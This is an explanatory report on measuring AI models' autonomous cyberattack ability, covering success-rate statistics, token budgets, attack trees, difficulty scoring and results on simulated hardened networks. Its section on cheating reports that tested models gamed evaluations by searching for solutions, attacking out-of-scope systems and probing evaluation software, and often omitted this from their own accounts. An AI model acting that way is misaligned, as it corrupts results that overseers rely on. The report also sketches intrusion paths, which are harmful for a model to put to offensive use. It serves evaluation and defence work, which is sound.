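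The early failures on Cooling Tower are even easier to misread as weakness at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview both got stuck before reaching that equipment, in the ordinary office-type systems that an attacker has to pass through first. As AISI pointed out, the result didn't show how Mythos Preview would handle the industrial part. An evaluator could test that by starting some attempts right next to the industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint's three completions in May are better evidence, since it had to get through every part of the range.

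### What ten attempts can establish

Going from three completions to six looks like a doubling of ability, but ten attempts are a small sample. A model with a fixed 45% chance of success would often complete three attempts in one set of ten and six in another. The intervals in the table use a standard method, the Wilson interval, to show which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with each result. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

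(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three successes in ten this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten it gives about 31% to 83%. The simpler textbook method, which adds and subtracts a margin around *p*, works badly for small samples. For no successes in ten, its margin is zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed, while the Wilson interval goes up to 28%.

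The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap between 31% and 60%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison of the two results is better. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The newer checkpoint may well be better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the two counts alone don't establish an improvement.

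If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At $85 an attempt, AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, that would cost about $3,600 per checkpoint. Evaluators can save money by running more attempts on tests where the results are still uncertain. AISI has released a tool for this, optstop, which stops a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough.

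Running more attempts on The Last Ones would not show how well a model performs on other networks. The Wilson interval accounts for chance variation between attempts on one network, but not for differences between networks, which can be large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. With only two ranges, an evaluator could easily pick one where the newer of two models scores lower despite being more capable overall.

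An attacker may need only one success. The criminals who want the pump drawings can make five attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance, at least one would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Replacing the 30% with the low and high ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of 43% to 99%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and nobody at the company notices the failed ones.

### Token budgets and the cost of success

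A long attack uses many tokens, some of them on false leads. AISI found that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have reported no completions for any model, including the checkpoint that succeeded six times in ten with 100 million.

Until late 2025, a low token limit mattered less because models tended to lose track of what they were doing and gained little from more tokens. AISI and Irregular, a cybersecurity company that tests AI models, found that this had changed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

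Success rates in that study rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a little over five points each. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. An attacker with a large budget could therefore succeed considerably more often than a test with a small budget would suggest, but each further gain of the same size takes many more tokens than the last.

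A fixed token budget also lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens required by 1.6 to 2. When the budget is too small, the agent still gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens during long ones. This can shift estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. For the best models on AISI's puzzles, the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

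Evaluators can report a curve across token budgets instead of choosing one budget. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each attempt has used when it first succeeds, then plot the share of attempts that had succeeded within each budget. Ten long attempts therefore also show how the agent would have performed with smaller budgets, as long as it doesn't change its behaviour to fit the limit. For The Last Ones, the curve instead shows the average share of the 32 steps completed within each budget.

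The curve also shows whether the evaluator stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the score rose during the last doubling of the token budget and convert this into a rate per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if the rate is below one percentage point. On AISI's puzzles, all ten models were still above one point at 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, three of five models were above it at 100 million.

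The other two models on The Last Ones had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability after relatively few steps. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, perhaps partly because an attempt that has completed all 32 steps cannot score any higher. A flat curve at a low score is better evidence of inability than a single low score, although a better scaffold might still raise that score. For these tests, AISI used a simple scaffold that summarised earlier work when the model's memory filled up and told the agent whether it had finished, but gave it no credit for partial progress.

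METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, suggests that evaluators can report the raw score at a reasonable budget if extra spending barely changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if the score changes a lot (METR, 2026).

Irregular proposed one such measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. At $85 an attempt, three successes in ten would cost about $283 each, and six in ten about $142 each. The statistical uncertainty in the success rate carries over to the cost, so three successes in ten are compatible with a cost per success of roughly $140 to $790. These figures use the price of Opus 4.6, so they illustrate the calculation and do not estimate what Mythos Preview would cost.

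Cost per success usually falls and then rises as the token budget grows. With a tiny budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is very expensive. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, but beyond some point most of the additional tokens go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless route. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. An efficient attacker might pay the lowest cost per success, but an attacker who badly wants a particular company's secrets may be willing to pay far more.

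The price of one attempt can be a misleading guide to the cost of a success. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI reports no completion of The Last Ones by DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the model's cost per success on that range is unknown. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would probably fail ten times in a row, but would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. A small test can therefore miss the danger of a cheap model that rarely succeeds.

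### Attempts that involve cheating

All of these measures are valid only if a success came from attacking the simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, shows that evaluators have to check this. AISI defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the test, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found such behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations and in every model it checked, although it hadn't prompted any model to cheat.

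The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI's suite had 95 puzzles when it tested GPT-5.5, and five attempts at each would make 475, so these rates probably describe the puzzles and not the ranges. The rates include cheating that failed, so they are not the share of successes that were false.

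AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of these attempts. It treats the amount of cheating found as a lower bound because the monitor may miss cases. The models' own accounts were unreliable. When asked, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI staff also read the records by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of AISI's knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. This review takes time and may become harder as models find less obvious shortcuts. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

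Once an evaluator has found the cheating, someone has to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the pump maker's range and obtains the drawing in four of them. In one of the four it found the answer in the evaluation software. In one of the six failures it also tried to cheat, but without success. The completion rate depends on the rule:

| Rule | Completion rate | Assumption about the two cheating attempts |
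|---|---|---|
| Count every success | 4 of 10 (40%) | The shortcut is as good as an attack |
| Count cheating as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | The agent would have failed without cheating |
| Exclude cheating attempts | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | The agent would have done as well as in the other attempts |

An agent shouldn't get credit for finding the answer in the evaluation software, even though real criminals don't follow rules. A real company has no such software, so this success doesn't show that the agent could steal the drawings from one. If the agent instead gets through the simulated company by using a flaw that the designers overlooked, the attack is genuine and should count, provided the rules allow it to attack that machine.

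Excluding the cheating attempts makes the model look better if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, because it removes attempts that would probably have failed. One of the starkest cases of cheating AISI found is consistent with this, as it occurred in an evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. But one case can't establish the pattern.

Counting cheating as failure is cautious when claiming that a model has an ability, but less so when claiming that a model is safe, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have managed the real attack. The evaluator can close the shortcut and repeat those attempts, which takes more work but tests whether the agent can succeed without it. AISI doesn't specify in its July post which rule it applies to the cheating attempts it catches. If evaluators published the number of cheating attempts next to the completion rate,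 readers could calculate the rate under other scoring rules.

### Attack trees

Completion rates and step counts don't show why an attempt failed, though a step count does show where it stopped. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of simulated attacks that some AI developers use, tries to record the reason as well. It uses attack trees, which are diagrams with the attacker's objective at the top and the possible ways of reaching it below. Each point in the tree lists what the attacker needs before that action can work.

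The pump maker's tree would have the stolen drawing at the top and the planted path below it, with each step as a precondition for the next. The print server would be a separate branch that doesn't lead to the drawing. If an agent tries to attack the workstation directly from the sales laptop, the evaluator can see that it has ignored a precondition, because the network blocks that connection. If it spends half its budget on the print server, it has chosen the wrong branch. If it goes to the backup server with the right plan but can't exploit the script, it lacks a technical skill.

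Irregular tests models at three levels. A task covers a single skill, such as exploiting the backup script on its own. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch. A campaign is a full attack with several possible routes and plenty of uncertainty. Comparing the levels could help show whether a stalled agent lacked a skill or lost track of the operation. AISI's step counts can't show this. If a model nearly always exploits the backup script as a separate task but stalls there during a campaign, it probably doesn't lack the skill.

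To build a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents, works out the decisions the attackers faced and turns them into a tree. It then builds a new environment around the tree, so that a model can't rely on having read about the original incidents. Some scenarios include simulated employees who respond to attempts at deception, or meeting recordings that contain passwords. Irregular records the model's errors, such as forgetting earlier information, planning a route to a dead end, and acting as if the network were in an impossible state.

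The description of CyScenarioBench is a working draft and contains no model scores. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to stop models learning them, so outsiders can't check the attack trees. Irregular also concedes that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse. An attack tree covers only the routes its designers thought of, so an agent that found a new way into the workstation might appear to have left the tree even though it had made an excellent decision.

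### Scoring the difficulty of a scenario

Irregular has a separate method to account for the unequal difficulty of steps. *Introducing SOLVE+* describes version 0.5 of the method, which scores how hard a scenario would be for a person. Scenario designers assign the score before any model attempts the scenario, so it measures the difficulty of the test rather than the performance of a model.

SOLVE+ divides offensive skill into six capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, writing programs that exploit them, gathering information, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. These are split into 21 smaller ones. For each of the smaller ones, a scorer chooses a number by comparing the step with written descriptions. One scale measures how widely the attacker has to search for information. A zero means that the challenge supplies the information. A three covers searching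 shared folders and settings on a captured machine for passwords, which is close to finding the pump maker's misfiled document. A ten means that the target is well protected and actively works against the search. The score for each capability is a weighted average of these numbers. Irregular has a colleague review the scores before it uses a new scenario.

The method then combines the five capabilities other than planning into a score for each step:

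step score = ln(*e*^*c*₁ + *e*^*c*₂ + … + *e*^*c*₅ − 4)

Here *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the capability scores. Because of the exponentials, the hardest capability mostly determines the result and the others add a little. A step with 3.0 for exploit writing and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2 overall, while a step with two capabilities at 3.0 scores 3.7. Subtracting 4 ensures that a step with zero for every capability scores zero.

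The step scores combine in the same way into a score for the scenario, and planning is added at the end:

SOLVE+ = planning/5 + ln(*e*^*s*₁ + … + *e*^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

The step scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and planning can add at most two points. Irregular calls results below 4 easy, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 hard, and 9 to 10 expert level.

The pump maker scenario shows what this adds to a step count. Suppose its five steps score 2, 1, 5, 3 and 2, with the backup script as the hardest, and planning scores 3. The scenario then scores 5.8 overall. If the designer replaces the company's own script with a well-known vulnerability that scores 2, the total falls to 4.3. The range still has five steps, and an agent that stalls at the backup server still completes 40% of them, but the step that stops it is now much easier.

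Irregular's example is a ten-step simulation based on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scores 3.4, but the whole scenario scores 5.4. Planning accounts for 0.8 of the two-point difference, and having to complete the other nine steps accounts for the remaining 1.2.

That allowance for length may be too small. Under the formula, ten steps that each score 3.0 come to 5.3 before planning is counted, and twenty come to 5.9. But an agent with a 90% chance at each step and no retries would complete ten steps 35% of the time and twenty steps 12% of the time. Irregular calls the two-point limit on planning its current best estimate. Its announcement doesn't compare the scores with how often people or models succeed, so it is hard to judge how much added difficulty 0.6 of a point should represent.

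Irregular also suggests using the scores to estimate uplift, reasoning that a model that completes an expert-level step gives expert-level ability to whoever runs it. This works best when the model can do the step without help. Otherwise, a novice may gain much less than the score implies.

Like AISI's estimates of human time, the scale also may not reflect how hard a step is for a model. A model with enough tokens can easily search a thousand wiki pages for one sentence, which would exhaust a person, but it may fail at a badly designed login page that a person would get past in a minute. A model could therefore pass a step that scores 7 and fail one that scores 3. Irregular publishes each step's score alongside the total, so an evaluator can at least see when this happens.

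## Hardened networks with no planted route

Step counts, attack trees and difficulty scores all depend on a designer who knows how the attack can succeed. Suppose the pump maker hires better administrators, who delete the old passwords and remove the backup system's excessive rights. An evaluator who copies the improved network can still check whether an agent steals the drawing, but has no list of steps to count and can't be sure that the theft is possible.

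### What a failure means

AISI describes its earlier ranges as containing vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". Planting the weaknesses makes a range easier to score and probably a little easier to beat. Designers seldom put something in a small network for no reason, so a page about backups on the pump maker's wiki is a better clue than it would be in a real company, where most pages are of no use to an attacker. False leads reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

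An agent can't find an unplanted route by guessing what the designers had in mind, so a success is stronger evidence of skill than on a planted range. A failure is weaker evidence of a lack of skill, because the network may simply be secure. A planted range rules this out, since its reference solution proves that the attack is possible.

As a rough illustration, suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model succeeds in half its attempts if a route exists, and a weak one never succeeds. On a planted range, a strong model would have a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures cut the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 3%. On an unplanted range with an even chance that a route exists, a strong model would fail five times in a row about 52% of the time (½ + ½ × 1/32), so five failures lower the probability only to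 34%. Even a thousand failures would lower it only to about 33%, because the evaluator couldn't tell a weak model from a strong one facing a network with no route.

One success by any model proves that a route exists. Other models' earlier failures on the same network then become much more informative, as they would have been on a planted range. Until a model succeeds, an evaluator can hire human experts to attack the network, but if they fail too, it is still unclear whether a route exists.

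Unplanted routes turn up even in carefully run systems. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026), AISI describes using models to look for mistakes in its own research platform. One model found a chain of five independent steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. Finding the chain cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

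This also suggests why the difficulty of an unplanted route is hard to estimate even after someone has found it. Experts can score each of the five steps or time themselves carrying them out, but that measures only how hard the route is to follow. Most of the difficulty may have been in noticing that the steps fitted together.

### Building Zero Energy

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI said it couldn't be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI planned to test this by simulating hardened networks with software that detects attacks on individual machines and people or programs that respond in real time. Zero Energy has the hardening and the detection software, but nobody responds to attacks.

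The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (Diario TI), which relies on another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC found no complete route to the objective. If this is right, the route was unknown to reviewers who had looked for one.

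The company has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, network management, and research and development. A forest is a self-contained installation of Active Directory with its own accounts and administrators. Taking over the corporate forest doesn't automatically give an intruder control of the research forest, so a salesperson's stolen password should be of little use there.

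Help Net Security lists some of the other protections. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary laptops. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, so an intruder can't easily alter it. Employees use single sign-on, so they prove their identity in one place and don't need a separate password for every service. Software on the machines blocks programs and behaviour that it recognises as malicious. The original pump maker had none of these protections, and its planted path would fail at the first step without the stray wiki password.

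The agent started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no account in any of the company's domains. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove this by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can often use this kind in place of the password itself. AISI gave the agent no guidance beyond the objective. The agent also had no internet access, so it couldn't search for a solution.

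### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models. Help Net Security and Constantin give these figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50 million token limit that AISI has used for its puzzles would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

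The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI needed to build the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares attacking a network with building one. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would take. The median run is a better guide than the fastest to what an attack would cost. The criminals who want the pump drawings could pay for almost exactly three median runs with their $500, if they could get a version of the model that would carry out the attack.

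With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network runs from 76% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is harder to estimate because Help Net Security and Thesis9 report that it failed every attempt but don't say how many it made. The upper limit would be 56% after three failures and 24% after twelve. The missing number matters much less for comparing the models. If Sol had made only three attempts and were just as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures in the fifteen runs would be Sol's is one in 455.

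The Astra models' successes show that the network had a route, so the lack of one can't explain Sol's failures. That doesn't mean Sol lacked the skill. Thesis9 repeats AISI's warning that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI also can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Zero Energy has no planned route, so AISI had no step count or estimate of human working time to compare with the older range's 32 steps and 20 hours.

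Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Completion rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but the medians suggest that the newer one was about 2.8 times as fast and cost about 40% as much.

AISI was particularly struck by how the models worked. According to its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Some of this work required knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and suggests that the models "may possess greater autonomous problem-solving capabilities" (quoted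 in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

The range itself may account for some of the change. A planted weakness can usually be exploited with a known technique, so earlier models had little need for original research. The records of Sol's failed runs would help show how much the range mattered. If Sol also tried to design experiments but did it badly, the new behaviour came partly from the new problem. If it kept repeating standard techniques, the Astra models probably do work differently.

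It would also be useful to know whether the 23 successful runs used the same route. Repeated success through one overlooked flaw would show that the model can reliably find that flaw, and fixing it might make the network secure again. Several different routes would be worse for defenders, because they would suggest that a network can follow good practice and still have many ways in. AISI's plural "attack paths" suggests there was more than one route but doesn't establish it.

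The results don't yet allow a comparison with other companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but AISI has reported no test of Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models.

Those tests would also help with a possible conflict of interest. SpecterOps, which helped build the range, has ties to OpenAI. *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) explains the firm's support for an OpenAI appeal in August. On 5 November, SpecterOps announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network, and AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began five days later. AISI ran the tests, and none of this is evidence that SpecterOps influenced the results. But a range that only OpenAI's models have attempted would be more convincing if none of its builders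 did business with OpenAI.

### Did the models beat a hardened network?

AISI concludes that the latest models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". Some of the caveats weaken this claim because they mean the network was less hardened than the description suggests. Others leave the claim true of this network but limit what it implies about other networks and attackers.

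| Caveat | Effect on the claim | A test that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured router | Weakens it considerably | A start outside a repaired network |
| Credential Guard disabled | Weakens it by an unknown amount | The same range with the protection on |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Probably weakens it slightly | The same range, fully updated |
| No security team | Narrows it considerably | A range with people or programs that respond |
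| No cloud services | Narrows it | A range that uses a cloud identity provider |
| Safeguards off | Narrows it | A test of the public version |

The misconfigured router is the most serious problem. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the company, so they could reach services including the domain controllers, the servers that hold a domain's accounts and check its logins. According to Diario TI, AISI's review had missed the error. The models never had to break in from outside, so the result isn't evidence that they could have. They may also have avoided much of the lateral movement that a divided network is supposed to force on an intruder.

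The models still had no passwords, Mathur reports, and the servers they could reach still had their own protections. The remaining claim is that a model connected to the internal network, but without an account on it, could defeat hardened servers. That would be a significant ability even if the models couldn't have got past a working router.

Because of the router error, the test can't show that the models would have got past good security practice applied correctly. It does support the claim that well-run networks contain mistakes and that models can exploit them. The error arguably made the range more realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too, and AISI had also found an unplanned route through its own research platform.

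The effect of turning off Credential Guard is harder to assess. Credential Guard protects login credentials that Windows keeps in memory, even from an intruder with administrator rights on the machine. It doesn't protect the database on the domain controllers that stores the objective, the domain Administrator's hash. Turning it off would have helped the models most if they collected other people's credentials along the way, which AISI can check in the records of the successful runs. The same question arises for the related Windows protections that AISI turned off.

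The missing patches probably matter less. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November on systems last updated before September, so the network lacked at least two months of security fixes that a fully updated company would have had. But with the internet off, the agents couldn't look up recently published flaws and would have had to find them themselves. AISI also described original research, which makes it less likely that the attacks depended on an already published method.

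The absence of a security team is consistent with the claim, because a company can configure its network well and leave it unwatched. But it limits what the result means in practice, since much of the purpose of hardening is to slow an intruder until somebody notices. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, and a team that noticed it in the first hour might have disconnected it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

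AISI acknowledges that a network with no cloud services is unusual today. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users or neglected old systems, so the models had fewer opportunities but also less to search. Haigh suggested that the range may be more secure than many live networks, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Results on Zero Energy may therefore understate the risk to companies with old, neglected servers.

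Disabling the safeguards changes who can use the model's hacking ability, but the model has that ability either way. OpenAI's public version limits help with hacking, so ordinary customers shouldn't expect the same results. Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable skills to appear during 2027, and anyone who runs one can try to remove its safeguards.

AISI says readers should treat its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because an agent with a better scaffold, a larger budget or human steering might achieve more. This is right about elicitation, but the router error may have inflated the results. A model that always succeeded on the faulty network could do worse once AISI repairs it.

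The repair will bring back the calibration problem. Mathur reports that AISI also plans stronger network isolation. If every model then fails from the outside start, AISI won't know whether the models are too weak or no outside route exists. The inside start will help, because a model that succeeds there but fails from outside must have trouble with the boundary. AISI could also hire human experts to attack only the boundary, or keep the faulty version as a test it knows models can solve.

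Evaluators can measure partial progress on such a range without a list of steps by using tripwires, which are signals that record when the agent has gained a particular right or taken over a particular machine, whatever route it used. On a network like Zero Energy, evaluators could place one on the first ordinary account, one on an administrator's account in the corporate forest and one on any machine in the research forest. An agent that found a direct way to the research domain would skip most of the tripwires, as it would with milestones on a planted path.

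### Real products with no planted flaws

Zero Energy is one network, so a mistake by its builders affects every result. Irregular's FrontierCyber spreads this risk over 226 challenges. Each uses a real, current software or hardware product and sets an objective that the evaluator can verify. Irregular plants no vulnerability and chooses no route in advance. Some challenges require the model to discover a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. Others can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistically configured system.

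Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were only partly right. Astra did best on the Easy challenges and solved none of the Elite ones, but it did better on Hard than on Medium. Sol's success rate was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard. Models may find different things difficult than people do. Or the Medium group may contain more challenges with no solution, which nobody could have known when assigning the labels. The Elite result rests on a small group. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved and the four groups cover all 226, there can be fewer than 30 Elite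 challenges.

A large set of challenges can compare models well even if some of the challenges are impossible and nobody knows the highest possible score. If a quarter of the 226 have no solution, both models' scores are a quarter lower than they would be with those challenges removed, but Astra still solved 2.5 times as many as Sol.

Such a comparison needs a fixed set of products. Manufacturers constantly update them, and Irregular is reporting the vulnerabilities that Astra found so that the makers can fix them. Each success may therefore remove a route that the next model could have used. Irregular avoided this problem for Astra and Sol by testing both on the same snapshot of the benchmark. If an evaluator keeps using an old snapshot, however, newer models may have been trained on descriptions of its vulnerabilities.

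OpenAI met this difficulty with a different benchmark, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Because those vulnerabilities were known to exist, a failure couldn't mean that there was nothing to find. But Astra also discovered and used two more that nobody had known about, which shows that a test of known flaws can contain unplanted routes too.

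Irregular's other tests suggest that the lack of planted routes only partly explains the large difference between Astra and Sol on FrontierCyber and Zero Energy. The models look similar on Irregular's short, well-defined tasks because Sol was already close to the maximum, with average success rates of 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Astra reached 100% in both. But on CyScenarioBench, which uses long planted attacks, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%, a ratio almost as large as on FrontierCyber, where the models search for unknown flaws.

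### Two meanings of "hardened"

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but Irregular reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular doesn't define a fully hardened target or say how many it tested, but its examples suggest what the phrase means.

In one example, Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code inside the browser. Browsers normally run web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage such code can do. Irregular had disabled the sandbox for the test, so an attacker would have needed a second vulnerability to compromise an ordinary user's browser. In another example, an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them on a modern, fully updated phone. That is a real security failure, but it falls far short of control of the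 phone. The most serious example is a flaw in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. The latest release had the flaw, so an up-to-date product isn't necessarily fully hardened in Irregular's sense.

Irregular probably means a product with all its layers of protection switched on, so that an attacker has to defeat each in turn. If a model had a 40% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three independent layers, it would get through all three about 6% of the time. This would explain why Astra found serious flaws in many products but had no success against the best-protected ones. The budget may have been another reason, since finding several flaws takes longer than finding one.

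AISI hardened Zero Energy differently, by taking ordinary commercial products and configuring them well. An intruder may not need a flaw in any product, because the products may trust one another in a way that nobody intended. The engineers of a leading browser have had years to strengthen it against constant attacks, while AISI and SpecterOps had five months to secure their network and overlooked an error in the router. A model could well beat the network but fail against the browser.

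Both tests also ran with some standard protections off, which made the targets easier to attack. The browser had no sandbox, and the Windows machines had no Credential Guard. By Irregular's standard, Zero Energy might not count as fully hardened.

OpenAI reports that in its own expert-led tests, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. One escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. This seems to conflict with Irregular's finding, but the products, their settings and the experts' contribution may all have differed. OpenAI has an interest in how people see its models, though a company about to release a model has little to gain from exaggerating how dangerous it is.

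Evaluators could prevent much of this confusion by listing which protections were on and which were off, as AISI did in part for Zero Energy. The wording also matters for policy because OpenAI uses "hardened" to define its Critical threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A reader who knows only that a model has beaten a hardened system can't tell whether that system was a carefully configured company network or a browser with every layer of protection in place.

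## Monitoring and active defenders

"Defended" is even vaguer than "hardened". Evaluators may use it for a network that keeps intruders out, one whose software blocks some of their actions, one that records those actions, or one where somebody stops the intruders. An agent can get past the first three kinds of defence and still fail against the fourth.

### Four meanings of "defended"

Suppose an agent starts on the pump maker's sales laptop at nine in the morning and needs until five in the afternoon to steal the drawing. Prevention consists of measures put in place before an attack to make it harder, such as strong passwords, security updates and a segmented network. Here, the firewall blocks the laptop from reaching the engineers' machines, but this only delays the agent, which takes the longer route through the backup server.

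In automated blocking, software stops a particular program or connection according to a fixed rule. For example, antivirus software might delete an agent's program from a backup server. The agent might then alter the program and carry on, as some agents did in AgentCyberRange.

Detection without response means that the company has evidence of the attack but doesn't act on it in time. For example, the monitoring system raises an alert at one o'clock because a salesperson's account is running commands on the backup server. The administrators only read alerts on Mondays, so nobody sees it before the attacker sends the drawing out of the company at five, and the alert is only useful for investigating the theft afterward.

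Detection with response needs a person or program that acts during the attack. If an analyst reads the same alert at ten past one, disconnects the laptop and suspends the account, the agent loses its only access nearly four hours before it would have finished. It fails, even though its skills and its actions up to that point are the same as before.

Zero Energy tested only the first two kinds of defence, since it had no human or AI incident response, as Help Net Security notes. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" a team that is watching and responding. These require different abilities, concealment and speed, and a model may have only one of them.

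### Alerts in the score

Ghanem says he would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid a monitoring system. The easiest way to start is to install monitoring in the range, record every alert and let the agent continue.

The number of alerts an agent triggers depends on the monitoring as well as the agent. AISI used an AI agent to search for mistakes in a copy of its research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agent did. A more advanced system flagged some of its actions, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An evaluator with only the basic system might have concluded that the agent was very stealthy.

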